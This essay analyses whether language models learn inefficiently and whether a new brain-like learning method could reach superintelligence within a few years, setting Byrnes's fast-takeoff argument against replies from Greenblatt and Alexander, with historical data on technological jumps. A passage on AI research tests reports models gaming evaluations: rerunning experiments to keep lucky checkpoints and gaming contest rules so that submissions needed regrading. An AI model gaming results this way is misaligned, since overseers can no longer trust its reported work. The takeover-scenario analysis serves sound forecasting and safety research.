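Patel finds the same pattern in later training. To teach a model to produce polished Word documents or draft securities filings, companies hire hundreds of experts in that skill to write examples and marking schemes. The model then attempts each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. He also cites a finding that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Outsiders can copy data by querying a rival's model, but not its training tricks, so he infers that data drives most of the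 progress. The short gap is some evidence for this, though rivals may also discover the same tricks independently.

Results can still improve despite this. A model that needs a million practice tasks to learn a job can then do that job in billions of conversations, so it needs very little training per conversation. Language models can therefore get better at most common work while remaining poor learners, which makes the two meanings of "plateau" easy to confuse.

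### Whether larger models would close the gap

A popular answer is that models are simply too small. Larger networks learn more from each example, and by Patel's figures the brain has around 100 trillion connections, against roughly 5 trillion parameters (adjustable weights) in a leading model. The formula that researchers at DeepMind fitted to their training runs in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law, allows a rough check:

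L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from having too little data.

Suppose a developer has spent a fixed computing budget in the best way. The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D, so a model with 1 per cent more parameters has to make do with about 1 per cent less data. At the best split, such a swap leaves the error unchanged, which requires

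a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

The parameter term is therefore b/a times the data term, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ. Now let the model become infinitely large. The parameter term disappears, and the amount of data D′ that gives the same error as before satisfies

B/D′ᵇ = (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the published values a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this is 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5. Other researchers later corrected the constants, which lowers the result to about 7. So even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 8, while the gap to be explained is a factor of tens of thousands or hundreds of thousands.

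The result depends on where the model starts. Companies often train a fairly small model on far more data than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. If a model has had ten times the recommended data for its size, an infinitely large one could match it with about 1/29 as much data. Reusing the same text up to four times also works nearly as well as finding new text. Allowing for both, the gap is still a factor of hundreds at least. The formula describes one way of training networks of moderate size, so applying it to an infinite network is a large extrapolation. Patel takes the gap to mean that people are on a different curve, and it does suggest that larger models alone would not close it.

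A deeper problem is that the formula holds prediction error constant, and people are not very good at predicting text. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, points out that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to guess the next word better than people do. GPT-2 learned from about 40 gigabytes of text, roughly 10 billion tokens, which is only 50 times what a person takes in by adulthood. Judged by prediction alone, the human advantage is therefore much smaller than it looks from the raw count. People are far ahead in what they can do with what they have read, which the Chinchilla law doesn't measure.

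### The reply that adults have already learned a great deal

Defenders of current methods think most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. In their view, an adult learns a new task quickly by drawing on prior experience, including years of seeing, moving and talking, while a network that starts from random weights has to learn what that experience taught along with the task.

A 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues supports the view that a large part of the human advantage in a new game is knowledge brought from elsewhere. People needed under two minutes to finish a simple platform game, but more than twenty when it was disguised so that ladders no longer looked like ladders and monsters no longer looked dangerous. Their exploration also became close to random. The disguise had little effect on a program that had never relied on such cues.

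Language models also learn quickly when they have a good basis to build on. Shown one example of an unfamiliar notation, a model can often use it straight away. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The score counts only what happens during the game, not the trillions of training tokens that came before, so the model is an efficient learner with an enormous amount of prior experience, as the defenders say people are.

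They add that companies have had little reason to economise on text, because it is cheap. Researchers who have tried to use less data have made progress. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that Mithil Vakde trained from scratch on about a thousand ARC puzzles, using one gaming graphics card for an hour and a half. EfficientZero V2, a system that learns a model of a game and plans with it, beat the human average across a set of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play, although people still did better at many games that require long exploration.

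Defenders most often point to two kinds of earlier learning, and Patel answers both. The first is evolution, which he argues cannot have stored a trained network in our genes, because the genome has about 3 billion letters, far too few to list the strengths of the brain's connections. He thinks evolution supplied good settings and goals for learning, but the learning itself happens within one lifetime. The second is the images and sounds a child takes in, which LeCun also cites. Patel and Byrnes both give the familiar reply that people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else.

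Patel's best point is that if long preparation fully explained why language models need so much data, a fully trained model should learn its next skill from as little data as an educated adult needs. An experienced programmer doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, but companies still pay large numbers of experts to teach models each new skill. The defenders' example of the unfamiliar notation doesn't quite answer this objection, because what the model picks up is usually shallow and disappears when the conversation ends, and deep, lasting skill still requires a lot of data.

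Branwen finds none of the usual explanations satisfactory. One is that the brain has a far better learning rule, but every proposed substitute for the standard rule has so far done no better. Networks also do about as well as people or animals in several tests where both get the same small amount of data. He guesses that developers should train enormous networks very aggressively on small, varied collections of text, which nobody has tried at full scale. If it worked, the missing ability would depend on how developers train neural networks, and the successor to today's models might be built from familiar parts.

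### Driving and robots

LeCun likes to test claims about AI against the physical world. He often says that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot can do the chores a child can. Patel adds that even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience count as training, Waymo and Tesla have used at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data.

Critics of the comparison stress the limits of a car's computer. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion parameters at low precision. The brain has thousands of times as many connections. A small network needs more data to make up for its size, so the number of miles driven partly reflects the car's limited memory.

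Byrnes has a version of the argument that avoids this problem. He imagines giving a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then 30 hours of driving lessons. He says no existing program would drive like a person afterward, and that if one could, companies would have used it instead of collecting so many miles of driving data. Defenders reply that such a system might work but would be too large for a car and expensive to train. Nobody has run the experiment, so the miles driven by Waymo and Tesla do not settle the question.

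Robotics is a stronger case for LeCun, because the hardware is already good enough. As Patel notes, a person can learn within hours to do useful work with an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control. AI systems have had millions of hours of demonstrations and still cannot handle complex, open-ended tasks. But Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, which shows that an inefficient learner can still become good at a difficult physical job if someone pays for enough data. Robots may improve in the same way, one job at a time. An AI that needed a company to pay for new data for each job would be very different from the AI of the old takeover scenario, which taught itself whatever it needed.

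### Continual learning

As far as is publicly known, the leading language models keep their weights fixed while people use them. What they learn on the job has to fit into the context window, which is the text a model can consider at one time, or into notes it can look up later. The gains on ARC-AGI-3 show how much good note-keeping can help. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that much longer context windows might be enough.

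Byrnes thinks this confuses keeping track of information with acquiring knowledge. He argues that no system of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert without the 20 years in between, and that no context window, however long, would turn GPT-2 into GPT-5. He imagines putting a textbook on an entirely new science, unlike anything in the training data, into a model's context window. He doubts the model could understand the field well enough to criticise it and add to it, because most of what a model knows is in its weights.

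He also argues that imitation cannot supply the missing process. If a transformer is trained to predict a game-playing program's moves as the program improves over a million rounds of training, and its weights are then frozen, it may be able to play as the program did early or late in training. But to reproduce the improvement, it would have to simulate, while running, how a million updates change another network. Similarly, a language model can imitate a person who has studied algebra for a month, but it can't reproduce the learning that took place during that month.

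This is a good argument against relying on imitation alone, but developers can also update the weights. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a method called Doc-to-LoRA. Teaching a model the contents of a document usually takes many rounds of further training. Sakana trained a second network to read the document and produce, in one step, a small set of extra weights with much the same effect. Putting information into a model's weights this way takes little computation, but that doesn't show that a model can discover things and keep building on them for years.

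A more ambitious plan is to run many copies of a model for a week, select their best work, and train the next version on it. Human knowledge also passes from one generation to the next in this way. Byrnes expects this loop to go wrong. Training a model on everything it writes teaches it nothing, since it already predicts its own output as well as possible. Training it only on its conclusions could add something, but it would also entrench its mistakes, and later work would build on them.

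That objection depends on whether anything outside the model catches its mistakes. A proof checker can do this in mathematics, as one did for AlphaProof. Experiments and working software can also do it, but more slowly. Byrnes's worry is reasonable in fields without quick checks. He adds that people created mathematics without proof checkers. The most likely near-term outcome is continual learning that works well in mathematics and programming but badly elsewhere. It would be a hybrid in which language models explore and keep only what passes an external check.

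### What would count as a refutation

Byrnes guesses that if he spent a year inventing a complicated programming language and published none of it, a coding model would be worse at using it than he is. Nobody could have bought training data for such a language. A fair test would give the model the manual and plenty of time to practise. If the model became as fluent as the inventor and kept improving for months, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view.

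Byrnes's larger test is to seal off a data centre for the equivalent of a hundred years. He expects that human geniuses in the same isolation would develop whole new sciences, but that language models would not. A smaller version is feasible now. A group of models could work for some months without new human data in a field that hardly exists yet, and outside experts could judge whether the later results depended on concepts the models had invented earlier. The models' mathematical results from 2026 do not pass this test, because most of them answered questions that people had already posed. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027 to test whether systems can create new ideas. A high score would count against Byrnes's view only if he and others agreed beforehand that the tasks were new enough.

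The opposite view, that familiar methods will close the gap, also needs a test, and a good one is how much expert data a company has to buy to teach its model one more skill. Higher benchmark scores can't test this view because both sides expect them. If familiar methods are closing the gap, the amount of data needed should fall quickly as models grow and learn more. If it stays about the same over several generations, while models improve only in the areas where companies spend money, the view's defenders will have been wrong about what early learning can do. They would also be wrong if someone trained a new kind of system on a few hundred million words and it learned new jobs as easily as an adult.

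It would be harder to say which side was right if a hybrid succeeded. If a company gave a language model a working way to update its weights and it then learned like a person, the defenders would credit the language model and Byrnes would credit the new learning method. Neither view would settle whether the system's abilities could still be predicted from the size of its last training run, which is what matters for the old takeover scenario.

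## The argument that a new method would become superhuman quickly

Byrnes expects that a company that found a better way for machines to learn would need two years at most to turn it into superintelligence. *Foom & Doom 1*, published in June 2025, gives his reasons. Unlike Yudkowsky's, they do not depend on an AI that improves itself, which is an important difference.

### Byrnes's argument

The argument runs as follows:

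1. A fairly simple general learning algorithm exists, because the human brain runs one. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes thinks it starts out more or less random and learns nearly everything. Its design has to fit in the genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets.
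2. Language models use a different algorithm and will never reach superintelligence. Byrnes states this as his belief and does not defend it in the essay.
3. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate what people have written. The new method would not imitate, so it would have to work its way up to human understanding, as AlphaZero worked its way up from random moves.
4. Anything that could keep such a system below superintelligence would already have kept it from being useful. By the time it does something impressive, most of the work is over.
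5. The human brain is far from any limit. A machine version could have more neurons, run faster, be more curious, copy itself and merge what the copies learn.
6. Very little work therefore lies between a method that looks irrelevant and superintelligence. Byrnes guesses 0 to 30 person-years of research, spread over 0 to 2 years.

A team of 15 could do thirty person-years of work in two years, and SSI's roughly 50 employees could do it in about seven months. In Byrnes's reading, the same stretch of development takes millions of person-years in AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence.

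He says a method looks irrelevant if it wins a few benchmarks and has some niche uses but hardly anyone sees it as a path to general intelligence. It becomes relevant once people use it widely for intellectual work or it does something visibly clever that language models cannot do. At the short end of his range, a single training run crosses that threshold and reaches superintelligence, perhaps in the same week. He expects training from random weights to adult human level to take a couple of weeks, because developers would have made training fast before anyone else paid attention.

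The third step depends on a difference in how people and language models learn from others. A language model copies what it has seen even if it doesn't understand it, while a person notices when something is puzzling. Byrnes also mentions Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children invented, along with its grammar, without a language to copy. A language model that had never seen a grammatical sentence would not start writing such sentences.

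Byrnes compares the superintelligence he has in mind to a million very fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. They might never have heard of cryptocurrency, but they could spend a day reading about it, which at their speed would be months or years, and end up understanding it better than any human expert. His timescale is so short partly because developers would only have to finish the learning method, and the system could pick up the knowledge afterwards.

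### Why it needs no self-improvement

Bostrom models the rate of progress as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, so progress can be fast either because the effort is enormous or because the remaining work is easy. Those who expect a fast takeoff from language models rely on enormous effort, because they think each improvement will be harder than the last but AI systems will do so much of the research that progress speeds up anyway. A million person-years of work would take 1,000 human researchers a thousand years, so on this view the AI systems have to do nearly all of it.

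Byrnes's argument depends on the remaining work being easy. If only 30 person-years of it remain, a team of 15 can finish in two years without growing or getting help from AI.

He agrees that the new system would be good at AI research and might shorten the last part of the process. But he thinks it would be good at research because it could figure out anything, so by then it would already be superhuman in most other fields. He believes Yudkowsky overemphasized AI that does AI research, since the critical part comes earlier.

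Some common objections to a fast takeoff barely affect Byrnes's argument. For example, a takeoff driven by self-improvement is less likely if AI researchers would soon run short of chips for experiments, but Byrnes expects the new method to need very little hardware.

### Whether weak versions would come first

Ryan Greenblatt replied in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that he thinks an incomplete version of the new method, which wastes most of its computing power, will come before a complete one. Companies would run it on large clusters because it would be useful only there. He therefore expects a system on a large cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

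He also doubts that an idea will be quick to develop just because it is simple. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet the field needed many years to get from the idea to today's models. Byrnes later examined those years of improvement, and in a note added in July 2026 he wrote that the gains, so far as they were real, came from features that a brain-like system would not share, especially the need for huge amounts of data and computation. That is a fair answer if the new system needs little of either, but Greenblatt disputes that it would.

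Byrnes accepts that weak versions of the new method would exist, but he thinks nobody would care about them because they would be worse than language models. They might also precede the finished system by only a few person-years of work. He argues that takeoff would be slow only if some obstacle kept an already impressive system below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. The obstacle could not be a lack of size, speed or copies, because developers could add these quickly. If researchers got stuck on a detail of the algorithm, they could consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

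Greenblatt suggests that the obstacle is efficiency. An early system might match top experts but need a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), he put recent AI progress at about 15-fold a year in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. At that pace, a thousandfold gain takes about two and a half years, not much longer than Byrnes's upper limit. They therefore disagree less about dates than about what happens in the meantime. In Greenblatt's version, expensive but very capable systems are at work throughout those years.

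Another commenter argued from evolution, which works by small changes that each have to be useful. If the brain's algorithm consists of, say, 20 innovations, an animal with only the first ten must have benefited from them. Researchers who had found ten might then have an AI that works like an unskilled person, or like a skilled one but is very expensive to run, and finding the other ten could take a long time. The genome has plenty of room for 20 innovations, so this could be true even if the brain's design is simple.

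But engineers who copy a finished design may not find the parts in the order evolution added them. Another reader pointed out that people developed the steam engine gradually, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. The same reader suggested that rats may already have all the basic innovations, in which case evolution spent the rest of its time on practical problems such as supplying a larger brain with blood. A researcher who had worked out a rat's brain could then scale it up by changing one number and buying more chips. Neuroscientists don't yet know enough about the cortex to say which picture is closer to the truth.

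### What Go suggests

Byrnes's favourite comparison is AlphaZero. He says it took a lot of work to get it to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to get it far beyond that. Greenblatt tried to quantify the second step.

He measures skill in standard deviations. If skill follows a bell curve, a player one standard deviation above the median is better than 84 per cent of the field, and a player two above is better than 98 per cent. In a field of several hundred thousand Go players, the best is about 4.5 above. Greenblatt counts a player at 2 as skilled and a program at 7.5, which is 3 above the best human, as strongly superhuman. The gap is 5.5 standard deviations. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds r standard deviations, closing the gap multiplies the computing power by

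10^(5.5/r)

He estimates that r is between 2 and 4, based on the record of AlphaGo Zero, which is closely related to AlphaZero. That gives a factor between 24 and 560, which he rounds to between 30 and 300. His general guess for r in AI systems around the level of top humans is 1.2, which gives a factor of about 38,000.

Whether these factors are large depends on where the system starts. Byrnes thinks researchers might use something like ten data-centre chips for a training run, and Greenblatt expects a large cluster. If the length of the run stays the same, the factors translate into chips as follows:

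| Standard deviations gained per tenfold compute | Increase in compute needed | Chips, if the skilled level took 10 | Chips, if the skilled level took 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24× | 240 | 2.4 million |
| 2 | 560× | 5,600 | 56 million |
| 1.2 | 38,000× | 380,000 | 3.8 billion |

A large AI company could provide 380,000 chips, so a system that started on ten could become strongly superhuman as soon as someone gave it the hardware, even at the least favourable rate. A system that already needed 100,000 chips would mostly have to wait for better algorithms or new factories. If its effective compute grew 15-fold a year, it would take between 1.2 and 3.9 years to become strongly superhuman. Greenblatt's arithmetic therefore supports a slower takeoff only if the first capable version is very inefficient, as he also claims.

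All the estimates of r are rough. Greenblatt took the Go estimate from a graph of one training run, in which AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to slightly above the best between hours 15 and 40. That is an improvement of 1.9 standard deviations for less than three times the computation. He warns that the curve of a single run can exaggerate the speed of improvement, and that the final version used a larger network and seems to have needed more computation to reach the same levels. He thinks r could be closer to 1 if the program is not allowed to search through moves while it plays.

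The figure of 1.2 comes mostly from language models. GPT-4, for example, did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. In this estimate, each tenfold increase also provides three times as many copies and a 25 per cent gain in speed, so 38,000 is too high if the only goal is better play.

Redwood Research also uses the correlation between brain size and IQ to estimate a gain of 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase in size. If the new method resembles the brain, this is the most relevant estimate, and at 6 standard deviations, closing the whole gap would take only about eight times more computing power. It is also the least certain estimate, because human brains vary in size by far less than a factor of ten.

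Using Go as the example also makes Byrnes's comparison look stronger than it is, because Go gives instant feedback and medicine and business do not. He would answer that a brain-like system, like a person, needs far less practice. Go is not evidence for that, because AlphaZero played far more games than any person could in a lifetime.

Byrnes also compares language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which played well but not as well as the best humans. Greenblatt pointed out that, on this analogy, language models would first automate a large share of human work, and the new method would then overtake the best people over a year or two, with vast computing resources. That would be fast, but a small team working in a basement would not have those resources.

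### Hybrids

The change could be more gradual than any of these estimates suggest if the new method were combined with imitation. Greenblatt argues that nearly every learning method can be. The brain does not imitate human text on the scale that language models do, but a machine version of it could do so before or while it learns in its own way. It would then be useful earlier, while its own learning method was still poor.

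Byrnes doubts that this would help. He says that a module in Alice's brain that made her repeat whatever she heard Bob say in the same situation would get in the way of her thinking. She benefits from predicting what Bob would say, but that is different from saying it herself. He expects a system that uses a lot of imitation to do no better than a language model, and his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years counts only from the point when a system does something that language models cannot.

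Greenblatt replied that takeoff is smoother if developers can use human data in any form to carry the new system gradually through the human range, whether one calls this prediction or imitation. His argument is stronger, because Alice's module shows only that one way of combining two methods is bad, and AlphaProof is a hybrid that works. Byrnes could still say that AlphaProof had a proof checker to correct it, and that nobody has yet combined a language model with a learner like the cortex.

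Money and attention would smooth the method's progress. Suppose a new way of updating a model's weights makes the model 5 per cent better at jobs that last for weeks. The company sells the improvement, and its rivals notice and put researchers on the problem too. The next version gives 10 per cent. In this case the method skips the stage in which it looks irrelevant, because it earns money long before it could work alone. Researchers find the easy improvements one at a time, and each one reaches customers.

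But a hybrid would also start from a much higher level than a system that learns from nothing. A model that can already write software and prove theorems would not have to reach human level first. If the added method worked badly at first, progress would be gradual. If it worked well at the first serious attempt, the company would have a system with a language model's knowledge and a person's ability to learn, and could immediately run it on the hardware that serves its existing customers. Hybrids therefore make a long period of weak versions more likely but do not guarantee it.

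Byrnes thinks there will be little worth adding in this way. He thinks the cortex's algorithm is the part that matters, and says AI researchers already know the brain's other useful tricks, such as learning from predictions of future reward. If he is right, developers would have nothing to sell until they understood the cortex.

### Whether progress would continue at the old rate

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expects a new method to change much less. His essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) is mostly about how soon one might arrive, but at the end he says it will most likely begin "wherever LLMs stop working, going at the same rate". He argues that companies have no reason to risk a new method while language models still improve with scale. If that improvement stops, he expects companies to spend a few months trying proposals they already have until one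 works and the old trend resumes.

He is probably right about the starting point, at least as the public would see it. A system that learns from scratch starts out far less capable than language models, but few people will notice it until it can do something those models cannot.

His claim about the rate is harder to defend. A method that starts below language models and ends up above them must be improving at least as fast as they are when it overtakes them. If N(t) is the ability of the new method and L(t) that of the best language models, and N passes L at time T, then

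N′(T) ≥ L′(T)

A system of this kind must therefore improve at the old rate or faster, possibly much faster. If language models have already stalled, L′(T) is zero and the inequality allows almost any rate. A hybrid does not have to catch up, so the inequality does not apply to it, and Alexander's forecast is more plausible in that case.

The supply of chips and electricity could still hold a new method to the same rate of progress. It has set much of the pace so far, and it would also limit a new method that needed as much of both. But Alexander himself notes that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and that a method invented in 2030 could progress faster because the computing power is already there. A method that went from 10 chips to 100,000 within a few months would get four tenfold increases. Even at Greenblatt's cautious estimate of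 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, that adds up to 4.8 standard deviations, nearly the distance between the median and the best person in a profession of two million.

The most important difference between Alexander and Byrnes is whether companies could recognise the right method in advance. Alexander imagines them picking a working method from many known proposals, while Byrnes thinks the right proposal would look useless until it was almost finished. The investment in SSI and AMI Labs supports Alexander's view, since investors are already paying to scale up methods that have no products, but the method that eventually works may not be among them.

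### Whether language models would find the new method

Many people who expect language models to keep improving accept that superintelligence may need a new method, but think that language models will discover it. The discovery would then be one more step as AI does a growing share of AI research. But Byrnes expects language models to help only in the way that other research tools, such as programming libraries and search engines, have helped. He is also not sure it matters who makes the discovery, because the problem he worries about begins afterwards.

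His stronger answer is about what happens after the new method is found. How fast the method improves depends on how much work remains, and AI systems good enough to find the method could also help finish that work. Ten thousand copies working at human speed would put in 30 person-years in about a day, although training runs and experiments would take longer than that. Discovery by language models could therefore make the takeoff sharper in calendar time. It would also mean that AI research had already sped up a great deal, so the jump would stand out less from the preceding trend.

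Tests from 2026 suggest that language models were not yet close to such a discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The human method comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning on code, a model is told only whether an attempt succeeded, not which of its thousands of tokens caused a failure. But a failed program usually also produces an error message. The human method has the model reassess its attempt with the error message in view, and trains it towards the tokens it would have been more likely to choose with that message. This gives the model a correction for each token instead of a single score for the whole attempt.

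Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15 per cent after correcting for how much its method slowed training. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, or almost nothing, according to the full report by Owen (2026), also called *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. Both models reran almost identical experiments and kept the luckiest results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

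Epoch also tested newer models whose training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but stopped after several disappointing experiments. None matched the original result, so the models had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying it out.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Epoch chose, from everything human researchers had tried, a method that had already succeeded, and most human teams with the same instructions and budget might have failed too. But the target was only a modest improvement to how companies already train language models. A replacement for language models would presumably be much harder to find.

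Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested more of the research process. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for GPUs. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the two results as conference submissions and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

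The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but dismissed them on the basis of small or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and when an AI reviewer criticised the work, they mostly added caveats. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work. Still, most ideas in a search for a new learning method will fail, and these agents were bad at recognising a dead end and starting again.

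Models have done better on problems where progress is easy to measure. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable cut the record time for training a small image classifier from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds by using lower-resolution data for part of the training. It also gamed the rules, and the testers had to regrade much of what it submitted. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes similar contests. An AI system made one piece of graphics-card code over 15 per cent faster than the best human version, mainly by carrying out a familiar strategy better. Human contributions include Muon, a new rule for updating a network's weights, which cut the training time of a small language model by 21 per cent. Discoveries like Muon are more relevant here because they change how a network learns.

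These results may soon be out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Most of the models in the failed tests already have successors.

In 2025, Byrnes answered the objection that someone would already have found a much better learning method if one existed. He pointed out that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a million-dollar prize and the promise of lasting fame, and that this did not mean the proof had to be complicated. The proof from November 2026, which mathematicians had missed for 167 years, supports his main point that a long failure to find something is poor evidence that it doesn't exist.

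But the proof also weakens his claim that language models will only be ordinary research tools, since one helped find this hidden idea 17 months after he wrote. Language models may be worse at finding a new learning method. The Riemann hypothesis is an exact statement, and mathematicians can check a proof line by line. Nobody can state exactly what the missing method has to do, and testing a candidate takes the kind of experimental work that went badly in Epoch's test. The example still supports the view that a better method could exist, but no longer the view that people would have to find it mostly by themselves.

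### The premise that carries the most weight

Several of Byrnes's premises could be wrong without much slowing the takeoff he describes. If language models discovered the method, the remaining work would be just as easy. If the brain's algorithm had 20 parts that each took 30 person-years to work out, a company with 1,000 researchers could supply the 600 person-years in about seven months. A large company would still have enough hardware if the new method needed a thousand times more than he thinks.

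His argument depends on the claim that nothing would hold the system at a middling level once it had become useful. Person-years are a poor measure of this, because people cannot divide up work that has to happen in order. If researchers had to find the 20 parts one after another, and each took six months of training and testing before anyone could see what was still missing, the work would take ten years, however many people or AI systems took part. Slow real-world experiments could have the same effect.

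Byrnes's main support for the claim is that he has looked for a bottleneck and cannot think of one, which is weak evidence about an algorithm nobody has seen. In 2017, few people could have listed the problems that lay between the first transformer and a useful assistant. The AlphaZero comparison adds some support, but it comes from a game with perfect feedback. Greenblatt expects early versions to be inefficient. That is a reasonable guess based on how other technologies have developed, but nobody has shown that a brain-like learner would have to go through that stage.

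Progress in language models since 2025 makes Byrnes's claim easier to believe but less important. He counts a new method as relevant only when it does something language models cannot do. Language models can now do much more, so a system that passed this test today would be closer to superintelligence than one that passed it in 2025, but it would also be a smaller improvement on the best existing AI.

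## What earlier shifts in AI and other technologies show about sudden jumps

Nobody can observe the jump that Byrnes predicts, but records of past switches from one technology to another show how abrupt those changes were. Some brought the equivalent of centuries of earlier progress at once. By the same measure, changes of method in AI have so far brought a few years of progress, or ten at most.

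### Jumps across technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) is a systematic search for such breaks by a research group that Grace co-founded, and the group kept adding cases until 2020. It defines the size of a discontinuity as the number of years by which progress arrives early:

discontinuity = (new record − old record) / earlier progress per year − years between the records

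If a record stands at 600, normally rises by 2 a year, and reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of normal progress in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 200/2 − 5 = 95 years. For exponential trends, the calculation uses logarithms. The group called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was regular enough that the new point clearly departed from it.

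The group examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the ratings of chess programs. It found jumps equal to at least ten years of progress in 20 of them and at least a century in 15. Only 12 trends had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events account for all of those jumps. The group had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 12 out of 38 is more like an upper limit than an average. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and includes a guess that about 4 would count as large and robust under the group's stricter rules.

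*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events. Four of them concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic: two telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight and the first intercontinental missile. The flight and the missile were both sudden jumps because each technology needed a certain range before its speed could count. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane was about as fast as an ocean liner, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes got gradually faster over the next 16 years, but the transatlantic record did not change until 1919, when one finally had the range to cross. It was about four times as fast as the best liner, a jump equal to roughly 350 years of progress at the earlier rate.

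Nuclear weapons also depend on a threshold, since a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half to twice the power of TNT per kilogram. Early atomic bombs had about 4,500 times the power of TNT per kilogram. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, and the United States spent the equivalent of $23 billion on the project. Yet the new bombs were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect.

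That contrast is common in the data. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. A builder can push one feature far by sacrificing the others. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and it lost money for years. Measures closer to a technology's overall purpose were smoother, which is some evidence against a jump in something as broad as general intelligence.

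Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discoveries of the late 1980s and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

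### Deep learning, transformers and Go

In the yearly ImageNet contest for labelling photographs, the best program got 28.2 per cent wrong in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that Sutskever helped to build, got 16.4 per cent wrong, while every other team was still above 25. At the earlier pace of 2.4 points a year, that improvement of 9.4 points would have taken almost four years, so AlexNet came about three years early. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also estimates that it came four years early if the logarithm of the error was changing at a steady rate, and six if the reciprocal was. Two earlier contests are too few to show which trend is right.

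AlexNet was a convolutional network, the type LeCun had built more than 20 years before. Such networks took that long to succeed mostly because data was missing and computers were slow. Fei-Fei Li's team needed two years and 49,000 online workers to label the first 3.2 million ImageNet pictures, and when the team presented the dataset in 2009, the conference gave it only a poster, according to Turing Post. AlexNet's builders trained their network on two gaming graphics cards, and the cards available a decade earlier had been too slow. Graphs in Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* show that nearly everyone in the ImageNet contest switched to deep learning within a year of AlexNet's win.

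Language models went through a similar change in 2017, when the transformer was introduced. Most earlier models were LSTMs, which read one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. A transformer can look back at all the earlier words directly. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained both types at many sizes and found that they followed different curves of error against size. LSTMs predicted the first words of a passage about as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones.

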